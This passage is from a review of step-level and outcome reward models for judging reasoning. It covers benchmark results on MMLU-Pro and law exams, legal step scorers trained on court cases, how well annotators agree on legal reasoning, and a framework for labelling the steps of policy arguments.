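- A **direct step scorer** returns a number for each step, and the lowest becomes the solution's score.
- An **outcome critic** writes a critique of the solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several critiques.
- A **step critic** writes a critique that marks each step correct or incorrect, stops at the first error, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its score is also the average probability of "Yes".

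In mathematics, where people labeled the steps, the results matched earlier research. The direct step scorer beat the direct outcome scorer, both critics beat both direct scorers, and the outcome critic was slightly ahead of the step critic.

On MMLU-Pro, the step scorers lost their advantage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each scorer picked the best of 16 solutions from each of five models.

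| Model writing the solutions | Plain vote | Direct outcome | Direct step | Outcome critic | Step critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The outcome critic was best for all five models, by about 2 to 5 points. Both step scorers still beat a plain vote in every row, so scoring steps helped, but no more than scoring the whole answer directly. The step critic came last among the scorers when choosing from two or four solutions, so Lee and colleagues are fair to call it uncompetitive there. With 16 solutions, however, its average is within 0.2 points of both direct scorers.

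They also tested the scorers on LEXam, a benchmark of law-exam questions, and on a medical exam, without training them on either. They used solutions from only two models because the others did worse than random guessing. Both critics clearly beat the direct scorers. The outcome critic beat the step critic on solutions from SmolLM3-3B, but the two were about equal on solutions from Gemma-2-9B. The legal exam therefore supports writing a critique before scoring more strongly than it supports scoring whole answers instead of steps.

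The comparison also gives outcome scorers an advantage they might not have in informal reasoning. Their training labels came from the answer key, and the test used an answer key too, so they learned from accurate labels for exactly what was tested. The step scorers learned from a language model's labels, which were probably wrong for about a quarter of whole solutions. In an ethical dispute with no answer key, someone would have to judge whole answers too, and those labels could be just as noisy.

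Lee and colleagues publish a legal example from the outcome critic's training data that shows how such accuracy can hide faulty reasoning. A shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. The solution correctly concludes that the shopper had no duty to act, but it also states that "Good Samaritan" laws protect people who fail to help. The critique notes that these laws typically protect people who do help, yet it still approves the reasoning. The critique stayed in the training data because its verdict on the final answer was right. An outcome critic trained on such examples may choose correct answers very well while approving false statements of law.

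### Errors that grow with length

Lee and colleagues argue that step scorers do worse on long solutions because each step is another chance for the scorer to make a mistake. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of steps and rejects an argument if any step seems wrong. If its mistakes are independent, it passes a flawless five-step argument 77% of the time, but a flawless 20-step argument only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

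or 36% of the time. To pass 90% of flawless 20-step arguments, it would have to be right about 99.5% of steps. Independence is the worst realistic case here, since a judge whose mistakes all fell on the same few arguments would pass up to 95%.

A low pass rate matters less when the judge only compares arguments of the same length. The judge passes a 20-step argument with one bad step only about 2% of the time (0.95¹⁹ × 0.05), so a sound argument still has a large advantage. The comparison becomes unreliable when lengths differ. A flawless 60-step argument passes about 4.6% of the time, slightly less often than a two-step argument with one bad step. A careful legal answer that works through every exception could therefore easily lose to a short, bad one.

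Lee and colleagues also prove a more general result for scorers that multiply step scores. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the errors in the step scores add up too. Let Δ be the total error in the logarithm of the solution's score and T the number of steps. Suppose that the error on each step has an average variance of at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance between nearer ones is never below −ρ. Then

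E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T,

where E means the average. If the errors are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. An error of 0.5 in the logarithm makes the score about 65% too high or 39% too low.

For outcome scorers, they prove that the error stays below a limit that does not depend on length. This follows almost directly from assuming that the variance of an outcome scorer's error doesn't grow with length. But an outcome scorer could also make larger errors on a 25-step argument than on a four-step one, and experiments would need to test whether it does. The proof for step scorers also uses the product, while the direct step scorer in the experiments used the minimum.

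The experimental evidence is mixed on whether solution length is the main problem for step scorers. Both kinds of step scorer got worse relative to the outcome scorers as solutions got longer. If length were the main problem, step scorers should also help least in the subjects with the longest solutions. Across the fourteen subjects, the correlation between average solution length and improvement over a plain vote was −0.61 for the step critic, only −0.06 for the direct step scorer, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the outcome scorers. With so few subjects, only the −0.61 is clearly distinguishable from zero.

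### Recoveries and lucky answers

Step scorers may also miss solutions that recover from a mistake, because their training data treats everything after the first error as wrong or leaves it out. Lee and colleagues tested this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer (15.3% of cases). The step scorers did especially badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. The outcome scorers did better and improved with size. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the team replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the outcome scorers had not simply memorised the answers.

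However, a solution with a wrong step can also reach the right answer by luck. The lawn solution fits the definition of a recovery, but the model calculates the perimeter instead of the area and never corrects the mistake. The test counts it as an error to flag such a lucky answer, and it does not show how many solutions corrected themselves and how many were lucky.

In law, a scorer should credit the ambulance answer for finding the statute, but not an answer that reaches "no penalty" by denying that an ambulance is a vehicle. An outcome scorer trained on the answer key learns to accept both answers, while a step scorer trained only up to the first error may learn to reject both.

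### Noisy labels and lost examples

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The direct step scorer's accuracy fell sharply as they flipped more labels, while the step critic was less affected. This experiment covered only mathematics, and a language model's labelling mistakes in law are unlikely to be random. If the labeller marks down every claim that is hard to look up, a scorer will learn to do the same, and more data labelled the same way won't correct it.

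Better labels helped somewhat. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash to replace about 60% of the step labels in the multi-subject data. This raised the direct step scorer's result on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B from 65.6% to 66.6%, still well below the outcome critic's 70.0%.

The step critic also suffered from having less training data. Another model, QwQ-32B, wrote the training critiques, and the team kept only those that agreed with the existing labels. For the outcome critic, only the final verdict had to match, but for the step critic, every verdict up to the first error did. If two labellers independently agree on 95% of steps, they will agree on all of a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. The filter therefore removed many long solutions, and the step critic trained on 94,156 critiques, compared with 171,780 for the outcome critic.

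Filtering kept 22.7% of the law solutions for the step critic and 51.6% for the outcome critic. Some of the losses came from formatting errors and length limits rather than disagreement. Filtering changed the typical length of solutions much less in law than in engineering or chemistry, so the loss of long examples probably explains little of the step critic's performance in law. Relaxing the filter raised the share of solutions kept from 28.0% to 45.5% across all subjects, but only to 24.9% in law. Overall accuracy barely changed, but because the relaxed filter added so few legal examples, the experiment is weak evidence about whether keeping more of them would help.

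The filter can also remove critiques that raise reasonable doubts. In a legal example from the step critic's training data, a neighbour testifies that a pedestrian always crosses the street outside the crosswalk, and the solution treats this as admissible evidence of a habit. The critique raises a doubt about whether "frequently" is enough, since some jurisdictions require more specific regularity, but it marks every step correct, which matches the existing labels. If it had marked the step incorrect because of this doubt, the filter would have discarded it. A scorer trained on the remaining critiques therefore gets fewer examples of steps on which two labellers disagree, which may be those where a defeasible argument is most open to challenge.

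### Beyond exam questions

Neither study tested whether step scorers can judge an argument that has no accepted answer. An exam question fixes the facts, so no new fact, such as the hospital having cancelled the call, can later change the conclusion. The ten answer options may also reveal which exceptions to consider. Both studies measured success by the final answer, and neither had lawyers or philosophers mark the individual steps.

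Multiple-choice questions also make lucky correct answers more common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a small set of possible answers makes the outcome a noisy signal of good reasoning. With ten options, a solution with worthless reasoning has about a 10% chance of being right, and 16 random guesses would include the right answer 81% of the time.

Newer studies with answer keys have also found smaller benefits outside mathematics. *PRIME* (2026) trained a model using a verifier that checks the derivation as well as the answer, and compared it with a model trained on answers alone. Checking the derivation raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 28.9% to 37.1%, but on MMLU-Pro only from 68.9% to 69.6%. On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that the better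 kind of check depends on the task. Step-by-step checking did much worse than outcome checking when the task was to follow detailed instructions. *GPRM* (2026), a step scorer with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.67 on a test based on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.77 for a much larger model that scores whole responses.

Few broad step scorers are available for other researchers to test. Only two could be obtained for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific and logical reasoning, and one of them was VersaPRM. A third, OpenPRM, was lost when its developers shut down their rented servers. VersaPRM's F1 scores on the benchmark ranged from 22.4 to 54.2. It beat one of the mathematics scorers in four of six comparisons, so broader training helped, but it still missed many errors or faulted many sound solutions.

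*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) tested VersaPRM on questions with short written answers instead of multiple-choice options. The model answering them could search Wikipedia between steps. For each question, the team sampled 128 attempts and compared the chosen answer with the accepted one, using an F1 score based on shared words.

| Question set | Plain vote | Weighted vote with VersaPRM | Weighted vote with PRO-Step's scorer |
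|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| HotpotQA | 54.6 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| PopQA | 49.2 | 49.5 | 50.8 |

VersaPRM's weighted vote was no better than a plain vote. When VersaPRM was used to pick the highest-scoring attempt, results got worse as the number of attempts grew, and they often fell below a plain vote. Kim and colleagues explain that VersaPRM scores whether reasoning is coherent but not whether the retrieved documents support it, so a larger pool gives it more chances to pick a convincing fabrication. Their own scorer checks both. Its lead was largest on HotpotQA, where it also had an advantage because some of its training questions came from that dataset.

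Their labelling rules, like those in *Beyond the First Error*, keep every step after a mistake. A step counts as good if it responds to a failed search with a meaningfully different one. A similar rule in law could credit a model for looking up a statute after reaching a doubtful conclusion.

*FaithMed* (2026), a method for training medical models, goes further by varying the criteria by type of step. It scores the opening step on how well it frames the question, a search on how well it gathers evidence, and a step that follows a successful search on how well it appraises and applies the evidence found. It then compares each step with others in a similar situation. A search can therefore earn credit for looking in the right place before its results are known.

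Such rules still need labellers who can apply them consistently. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps that QwQ-32B had already labelled under the same rules. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps that consisted of reasoning alone. The audit included only 50 of these reasoning steps, so the true kappa could plausibly be as high as 0.4. Such steps made up only 0.5% of the scorer's training data, but they would make up most of a legal or moral argument.

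## Step rewards for legal reasoning

VersaPRM's largest gain was in law, but it came on exam questions with an answer key. Many real legal disputes have something similar, because a court eventually decides them. Law also has written rules, so a labeller has more to check a step against than in policy or ethics.

### How law helps a labeller

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud case from Hunan province in China. A man called Deng took 50,000 yuan from a buyer for timber he did not own. He later confessed and repaid the money, and the victim forgave him. Chinese criminal law sets a prison term of three to ten years if the sum is "huge", and Hunan's rules count 50,000 yuan as huge. The court gave Deng three years.

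A labeller checking a model's reasoning about Deng can look up the threshold for "huge" in the statute. The definition of the offence lists the elements the answer must cover, and the court's sentence provides a reference answer. Moral philosophers have no comparable document that defines how large a harm must be to count as huge.

This help stops when the rule uses a word that lacks such an exact definition. Chen and colleagues give the example of pickpocketing, which requires that the theft happen in a public place and that the victim be carrying the property. A thief who takes a wallet from a passenger's pocket on a bus clearly meets both requirements. It is less clear whether a shared taxi is a public place, or whether people are carrying a bag that hangs on the back of their chair. H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. Words have clear cases and borderline ones, and rereading the rule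 does not settle the borderline ones.

Precedents may settle whether a legal term applies to a set of facts, but they can also conflict. Suppose one court has held that a shared taxi is a public place and another has held that it is not. A labeller can confirm that both decisions exist, but which one to follow may depend on which case is more like the present one.

A court's decision can also hide disagreement. If five judges split three to two, a label based on the ruling marks the dissenters' reasoning wrong. If a higher court later reverses the ruling, the reference answer changes even though the evidence and the model's reasoning stay the same.

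### A step scorer trained on court cases

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, come closest to reproducing the mathematical method in law. They collected 185,495 Hong Kong cases from 1900 to 2023 and kept 58,130 with complete records. GPT-4 extracted the claim, the facts, the points in dispute, the court's reasoning and the ruling from each one. The system reads the claim and the facts, and predicts whether the court supported or rejected the claim:

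1. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B identifies the points in dispute and reasons about them step by step.
2. A second version of the same model, the step scorer, scores each step.
3. If a score is below 0.5, the system assigns the error to one of eight types and applies a matching correction. For example, it may look up statutes and precedents, trace the step back to the facts, or recalculate damages with a short program.

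The training label for each step is the lowest of three scores. *Correctness* is whether the step fits the facts and follows proper legal logic, and *progressiveness* is whether it moves the reasoning towards the judgment. GPT-4 assigns both by comparing the step with the facts, the court's reasoning and the ruling. *Potential*, like a soft label in Math-Shepherd, is the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the court's actual ruling.

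The full system's predictions matched the court's decision in 80.27% of test cases, compared with 72.37% for Llama fine-tuned to predict judgments directly. Results for partial versions of the system show how much of this gain came from the step scorer.

| Version | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 72.37 |
| With disputes and stepwise reasoning, but no checking | 74.49 |
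| With checking and correction by a model that has only instructions | 78.12 or 78.40, depending on the method |
| With checking and correction by the trained step scorer | 80.27 |

Training a dedicated step scorer therefore accounts for about 2 of the 7.9 points. Checking and correcting steps accounts for another 3.6 to 3.9 points, even when the checker is untrained. With more than 23,000 test cases, a 2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of cases.

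Some of the gain from correction probably comes from legal research, which the versions without correction could not do. Removing the correction for misapplied legal principles, which looks up statutes and precedents, lowered agreement by 3.1 points, more than removing any other type of correction did.

A separate experiment used the legal step scorer to choose the best of ten answers, without any correction. Its choices agreed with the court in 76.82% of cases, compared with about 74% to 75% for a majority vote, a scorer of final judgments and a general step scorer. The benefit of legal step labels was again about 2 points.

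### Labels that depend on the ruling

Shi and colleagues wanted each list of facts to contain enough information to reach the court's decision, so they had GPT-4 add facts from the court's reasoning. They told it to look for facts that supported the final judgment. GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for descriptions that gave away the result.

One of the published examples suggests that they missed some of the court's reasoning in the list of facts. A liquidator asked a court to set aside a shirt company's sale of a quota for 330,000 shirts. The buyer had paid $5,500, while two experts valued the quota at $50,000 to $55,000. The court refused, partly because prices had fluctuated too much for anyone to judge this one with hindsight. The list of facts includes the same statement, but it is part of the court's answer to one of the two points in dispute, whether the price was far too low.

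Every system in the comparison received the same kind of facts, so those facts do not explain why LegalReasoner did better than the others. But its 80.27% score may overstate how well it would do with only the evidence the two sides presented.

Using potential causes a different problem. Suppose a model writes, "The buyer paid about a tenth of the experts' valuation, so the price was a gross undervalue." Many lawyers might find this step reasonable. But the court upheld the sale, so if eight of ten continuations set it aside, the step's potential is only 0.2. The label is based on the lowest score, so the step fails even if its correctness score is 0.9.

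There are only two possible rulings. If a step has potential P under one of them, and every continuation reaches a ruling, its potential under the other is

P′ = 1 − P

If an appeal court had reversed the decision, the same step would have had a potential of 0.8 and could have passed.

Potential alone would reward a false statement of law that led to the right result, such as the claim that an ambulance is not a vehicle. Taking the minimum of potential and correctness makes such a step fail because its correctness score is low, but it also penalises good arguments for the losing side.

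Shi and colleagues left out cases from Hong Kong's two highest courts, the Court of Appeal and the Court of Final Appeal, because the descriptions of those cases are often abbreviated. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion removes the cases in which judges most often argue about what the law means. It also removes most dissents, because trial judges usually sit alone. The filters the team describes check whether a record is complete, not whether a higher court later reversed the ruling, so some labels may be based on decisions that no longer stand.

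The team checked the scorer against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. It matched 85.7% of the labels, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4, a difference of three or four steps. They do not report how many of the steps were correct or how well the annotators agreed, so readers cannot calculate agreement beyond chance. Leaving potential out of the training labels reduced the match to 78.3%, while leaving out correctness reduced it to 80.6%. The hand labels therefore seem to have depended on the ruling at least as much as on GPT-4's assessment of correctness, perhaps because the annotators also knew who had won.

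### Rewards for the form of the reasoning

Several other projects reward legal reasoning without scoring each step separately. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, score Chinese legal answers on their style, their content and their chain of reasoning. The Chain score averages four criteria:

- **Order:** premises come before the conclusions that depend on them.
- **Completeness:** no necessary step is missing.
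- **Correctness:** each step does its proper job and has support.
- **Non-redundancy:** steps do not repeat or contradict one another.

If the task prescribes a list of steps, a program checks the answer against the list. Otherwise, a language model looks for defects and notes the steps where they occur. In both cases, training uses one score for the whole answer. To judge correctness, the language model checks whether facts or legal grounds in the text support each inference. Its instructions do not include looking up the law, so an answer that misstates a statute and then reasons consistently from it could score well.

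The team tested the criteria by using them to choose among five models' answers to each of 1,000 civil liability cases. GPT-4o graded the answers on seven parts of the analysis, from identifying the plaintiff to predicting the judgment. The five models averaged 45.41 out of 100, and the answers with the best Chain scores averaged 47.80. Choosing by completeness alone gave 47.43, so checking for missing steps was enough to get most of the improvement.

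The team then trained a reward model on pairs of answers with different Chain scores. Its choices averaged 50.46, barely above the 50.19 of an existing reward model not specific to law. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the trained model's score from 55.99 to 56.40, while an outcome reward lowered the score to 55.29.

Cai, Dai and colleagues attribute the benefit to supervising the reasoning that leads to an answer. The detailed scores only partly support this. The score for liability, the central question in these cases, was 35.05 before reinforcement learning, 35.20 after training with the Chain reward and 35.55 with the outcome reward. The improvement was mainly in damages and the judgment, while the score for identifying the dispute fell from 39.00 to 37.30. Legal experts helped develop the criteria, but the published tests of the Chain scores rely on GPT-4o's grades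 and do not compare them with lawyers' grades.

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, train models to predict judgments in Chinese criminal cases. The model writes four sections, covering the facts, the statutory articles, the charge and the sentence. The reward is

R = 0.75 × R_legal + 0.0625 × R_structure + 0.1875 × R_consistency

R_legal mainly compares the predicted articles, charge and sentence with the real ones. R_structure checks that all four sections are present and long enough. R_consistency averages three scores that use statistics and associations from past cases:

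- how probable the predicted articles are, given the facts;
- how closely the articles are associated with the predicted charge;
- how typical the predicted sentence is for that charge.

If past sentences for a charge have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a sentence s scores exp(−(s − μ)² / 2σ²) on the last of these. With a mean of 36 months and a standard deviation of 12, a 36-month sentence scores 1 and a 60-month sentence scores 0.14. The longer sentence might be right for an unusually serious offence, but this part of the reward would still favour the more typical sentence.

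The three consistency scores use only the case facts and the predicted articles, charge and sentence, not the model's explanation. A model could explain poorly why an article applies and lose no reward, provided that the section was long enough and the prediction was right. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards do not capture why particular facts satisfy a statute.

The training still seems to have improved the reasoning. Three legal experts graded each section pass or fail in 800 cases without knowing which model had written it. They passed 81% of the sections on statutory articles after the full training, compared with 66% after supervised training alone. For sentencing, the figures were 70% and 47%. The consistency scores had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with the experts' marks, so typical predictions tended to come with better explanations in these cases.

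Kang and colleagues also tested whether models respond to new facts, which matters for defeasible reasoning. In each of 500 cases, their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The fully trained model changed its article, charge or sentence in the expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 61% after supervised training alone.

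That result depended on how the training explanations were written. A larger model that knew the real judgment wrote them, but it was told to reason forwards from the facts. When the team let the larger model start from the judgment instead, the fully trained model answered correctly in only 60% of cases. Explanations that work backwards from a ruling may teach a model to justify a result without paying enough attention to the facts. This is a reason for caution about LegalReasoner's use of the court's reasoning, although Shi and colleagues did not run the same test.

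Chen and colleagues reward one part of their model's reasoning, the list of factors that affect a criminal sentence. The model can search statutes, legal books, past cases and sentencing guidelines. It lists factors such as the amount stolen or a confession, then predicts the sentence. A language model scores the list on whether the case facts support it. This score makes up 20% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the predicted sentence falls in the right range.

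On a test set of 1,698 cases, adding the factor reward raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points at all five checkpoints after training began. At the last checkpoint, accuracy was 38.4% with the factor reward and 36.2% without it. The reward checks whether Deng really confessed, for instance, but not how much a confession should reduce his sentence.

*Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers to Chinese legal exam questions. A correct answer earns 0.9 and the right format earns 0.1. A language model also gives the whole explanation a "legal validity" score of 0, 1 or 2, which counts for up to 0.2. The model checks the form of the argument and the citations, but the score depends on how closely the explanation matches the accepted answer. A correct answer in the right format can therefore earn 1.0 out of a possible 1.2 even if its reasoning is worthless.

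Unilaw-R1 scores individual steps when it answers questions. One model scores the steps and writes feedback, and another revises weak answers. After one round, accuracy on 800 questions was 50.5%, compared with 45.7% for a majority vote. An outcome scorer also helped choose among the original and revised answers, so the gain cannot be attributed to the step scores alone. Cai, Zhao and colleagues say they have not evaluated the step-by-step reasoning itself.

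| System | What the training signal scores | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| LegalReasoner | Each step | Fit with the facts, the court's reasoning and the ruling |
| LexReward (Chain) | The whole answer | Form and internal support |
| JPO | Four sections and the final predictions | Correct predictions, form and typical outcomes |
| Chen and colleagues' system | The list of sentencing factors and the sentence | Factual support and the correct range |
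| Unilaw-R1 | The whole explanation and the answer | The correct answer, with some weight on legal form |

### How well people agree on legal reasoning

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, had students mark the steps of legal answers. Four language models each answered 30 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, giving 120 answers with 537 steps before the conclusions. The students could see an expert's explanation of the correct answer. Three of them independently marked ten of the answers, and the kappas for their agreement averaged 0.82.

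Other studies have measured agreement on larger pieces of reasoning. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students classified the errors in 480 answers about Vietnamese law. In *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose the better of two legal responses.

| What people judged | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in each step, with an expert answer | Three students, 10 answers | Kappa 0.82 |
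| Pass or fail for each of four sections | Three legal experts, 800 cases | Kappa 0.73 |
| Types of error in a whole answer | Two law students per answer, 480 answers | Kappa 0.72 |
| Quality of a list of sentencing factors, from 1 to 10 | Three legal experts, 200 cases | Correlation 0.64 |
| The better of two legal analyses | Annotators, about 19 pairs | 65% raw agreement |

Most of these figures are much higher than those for the general quality of arguments, where agreement between individual raters was usually below 0.45. The highest comes from the study by Mishra and colleagues, in which annotators had an expert answer. They distinguish three kinds of error in a step: misinterpreting the law or the situation, inventing facts, and including something irrelevant. They say that annotators can find invented facts by rereading the question, but need the expert answer to detect a misinterpretation.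 That answer mattered a great deal, because 115 of the 131 error labels were for misinterpretation.

One of their examples shows why. Marla is in Denver for a two-year programme and has no settled plans for afterwards. The question is whether her legal home, or domicile, is Denver or Montana. Many models choose Montana because the programme lasts only two years. The expert answer is Denver, because her open-ended plans count as an intention to stay indefinitely. A labeller without that answer could easily make the same mistake, so two labellers could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

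The study also found that 9 of the 48 correct legal conclusions (19%) rested on at least one false premise. About the same share of correct competition-mathematics solutions in ProcessBench contained a wrong step.

Labelling each answer took 30 to 60 minutes, or roughly 5 to 11 minutes per step, counting conclusions as steps. At that rate, labelling a legal dataset the size of PRM800K would take between 73,000 and 146,000 hours.

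GPT-4o did the same work faster and found 87% of the steps that people had marked wrong. It also faulted 11% of the steps they had marked right. Because most steps were right, 44 of the 159 steps it faulted were false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the same instructions, passed only about 21% of the sound steps in one model's answers. A project that relies on a model for legal labels would therefore need to compare that model's labels with human ones.

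The kappa of 0.73 from Kang and colleagues is the strongest evidence on how well legal experts agree. It covers many cases, and the experts did not know which model had written each answer. Mixing weak and strong models made agreement easier, but only slightly. If the experts had marked at random, using each model's average pass rate for each section, kappa would have been about 0.11. However, each mark covers a whole section, and most of the cases involved one defendant and one charge. Experts might agree less on a disputed interpretation within a section.

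The experts had more room to disagree about sentencing factors, where their individual ratings correlated with one another at 0.64. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three experts' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.84, so a fourth equally good expert should correlate with it at √(0.64 × 0.84), or about 0.73. The language-model judge correlated with the experts' combined ratings at 0.59, so it is further from an expert's standard than a comparison with 0.64 would suggest.

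Agreement in *LegalRewardBench* was 79% overall but only 65% for analysis, which includes weighing evidence and identifying disputed issues. With two options, 65% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.3. This figure is based on about 19 pairs, so the true value could be much higher or lower. The pairs were also easier than average, because Huang and colleagues had selected responses with clearly different scores.

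In the same benchmark, five language models judged the pairs of responses with and without a reference answer. Seeing the reference answer raised their accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points on decisions, such as predicting a criminal sentence, but by only 2.4 points on analysis. A model can use a reference answer to check which response reached the right result, but the answer helps much less with comparing two analyses.

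### Scoring one legal answer

A case in *LegalReasoner* shows how these difficulties affect different parts of one answer. Ms Chen slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator, MTR. Lawyers often organise an answer by issue, rule, application and conclusion. Here is a short one based on the published facts:

1. **Issue:** Did MTR take reasonable care to keep the station safe?
2. **Rule:** The Occupiers Liability Ordinance requires reasonable care but does not make the operator responsible for every accident.
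3. **Application:** The records show a routine clean 30 minutes before the fall and no reported spill.
4. **Application:** Two witnesses contradict each other about the condition of the floor, so Ms Chen has not proved that it was wet.
5. **Application:** MTR hired a cleaning contractor, arranged regular inspections and put up warning signs, so it took reasonable care.
6. **Conclusion:** The claim fails.

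| Step | Confidence in a label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Ms Chen's claim alleges negligence and a breach of the duty of care |
| 2 | High | A labeller can read the ordinance and decisions that apply it |
| 3 | High | A labeller can read the cleaning records, though they may be incomplete |
| 4 | High for the contradiction, low for the inference | A court might believe one witness over the other |
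| 5 | High for the precautions, low for the inference | "Reasonable" has no exact threshold |
| 6 | High that it follows, if step 4 or step 5 holds | Either ground would be enough to defeat the claim |

Step 2 shows the benefit of step-level supervision most clearly. LegalReasoner at first wrongly treated MTR as strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had taken reasonable care. Looking up the ordinance corrected the mistake. A label on this step would be useful whoever won the case.

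Steps 4 and 5 each combine a record of the evidence with a judgement about it, so a project should label the two separately. The record can get a correct or incorrect label. For the judgement in step 5, a conditional label would be safer, such as "good unless staff knew about the water and left it there". The station had cameras, so a recording of an employee walking past a puddle could overturn that judgement even if the cleaning records stayed the same.

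The court dismissed the claim, but that does not confirm both grounds. A court could decide that MTR had been careful even though the floor was wet, or that nobody had proved the floor was wet. If a project labelled the steps using only the dismissal, it would reward both inferences even if the judge had accepted one and rejected the other. A labeller could use the written judgment, which may show which ground the judge accepted, but the label would still reflect one judge's view of what counts as reasonable care.

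## Judging the steps of policy analysis

Someone labelling legal reasoning can look up the rule and often the court's decision. Advice on what a city should do can rarely be checked this way, because no statute defines how much traffic is too much and no court rules afterwards on whether the advice was right. Policy advice also mixes facts, forecasts and priorities, which need different kinds of label.

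### The parts of a policy argument

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, expand one of Walton's argumentation schemes to cover proposals for action. Their version has five parts:

- **Circumstances (R):** the situation now.
- **Action (A):** what we should do.
- **Result (S):** the situation that the action would bring about.
- **Goal (G):** the part of the result that we want.
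- **Value (V):** the reason we want it.

The argument is that in R, doing A would bring about S, which achieves G, which promotes V, so we should do A.

Walton's scheme had only a "goal", which could mean any of the last three parts. To show why the difference matters, Atkinson and colleagues imagine someone in Liverpool who plans to take the 1.30 train to London to see a friend before the friend leaves for Australia. If the aim is to be in London by 4.30, the alternative is to drive. If it is to see the friend, the two could meet at Heathrow. If it is to honour the friendship, a phone call might be enough. A labeller can't tell whether an argument has considered the alternatives without knowing which of these the writer wants.

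The scheme has sixteen critical questions, which Atkinson and colleagues sort by the kind of dispute they raise. These are the main ones:

| Kind of dispute | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| What is true | Are the circumstances as described? Is the action possible? Would it have the stated result? Would the goal promote the value? |
| What is best | Could another action achieve the same result, goal or value? Would side effects harm this value or another one? Would the action rule out something better? |
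| How to represent the problem | Does the result include the goal? Are the result and the goal possible? Is the value worth promoting? |

Atkinson and colleagues expect investigation to settle disputes about what is true, and a shared vocabulary to settle disputes about representation. Disputes about what is best can persist even between rational people with complete information.

The categories are harder to separate in real policy debates. Whether a value is worth promoting is rarely just a question of vocabulary, and whether a charge promotes fairness depends on what people think fairness is. The question about side effects combines a prediction that they will occur with a judgement of how much they matter, so a labeller should mark the two separately.

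### A congestion charge, step by step

Suppose a model gives a city this advice:

1. Rush-hour traffic in the centre averages 12 km/h.
2. Private cars cause most of the delay.
3. A daily charge of £10 would cut car traffic by 15% within two years.
4. Buses would then cross the centre four minutes faster.
5. Saving bus passengers' time matters more than the cost to drivers.
6. So the city should introduce the charge.

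Steps 1 and 2 describe the circumstances, step 3 predicts the result, step 4 states the goal and step 5 supplies the value. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | Type | Evidence that could settle it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factual | Road sensors or GPS records | Days |
| 2 | Causal | Changes in speed when car numbers change for some other reason, such as a fuel shortage | Months, or longer if no such change occurs |
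| 3 | Predictive | Traffic counts, plus an estimate of traffic without the charge | Two years after the charge starts |
| 4 | Predictive | Bus journey times, with a similar estimate | The same, with early signs within weeks |
| 5 | Evaluative | None by itself; surveys can show only what residents prefer | No fixed time, though the council can vote |
| 6 | Evaluative | The evidence for steps 1 to 5, and a comparison with other options | As long as the slowest of these |

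Step 3 could have two labels. Before the charge starts, a labeller can judge whether experience in similar cities supports a 15% cut. Two years later, someone can check whether the cut happened. The labels may differ, because a well-supported forecast can turn out wrong. Only the first label is available in time to train the model that wrote the advice.

An objection to step 5 can succeed with one audience and fail with another. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes an extension of Dung's method for working out which arguments stand. Each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. An objection that the charge is unfair to low-paid drivers would defeat the proposal for a council that ranks fairness above saving time, but not for one with the opposite ranking. In their 2006 paper, Atkinson and colleagues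 treat factual arguments as promoting truth, which every audience ranks highest, so better sensor data would defeat step 1 for everyone.

A labeller could give steps 1 to 4 one label each and make the label on step 5 conditional on a ranking of values. But the ranking may change as the argument develops. Atkinson and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle's view that people typically form their preferences through practical reasoning instead of starting with them.

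### Ratings of intelligence analysis

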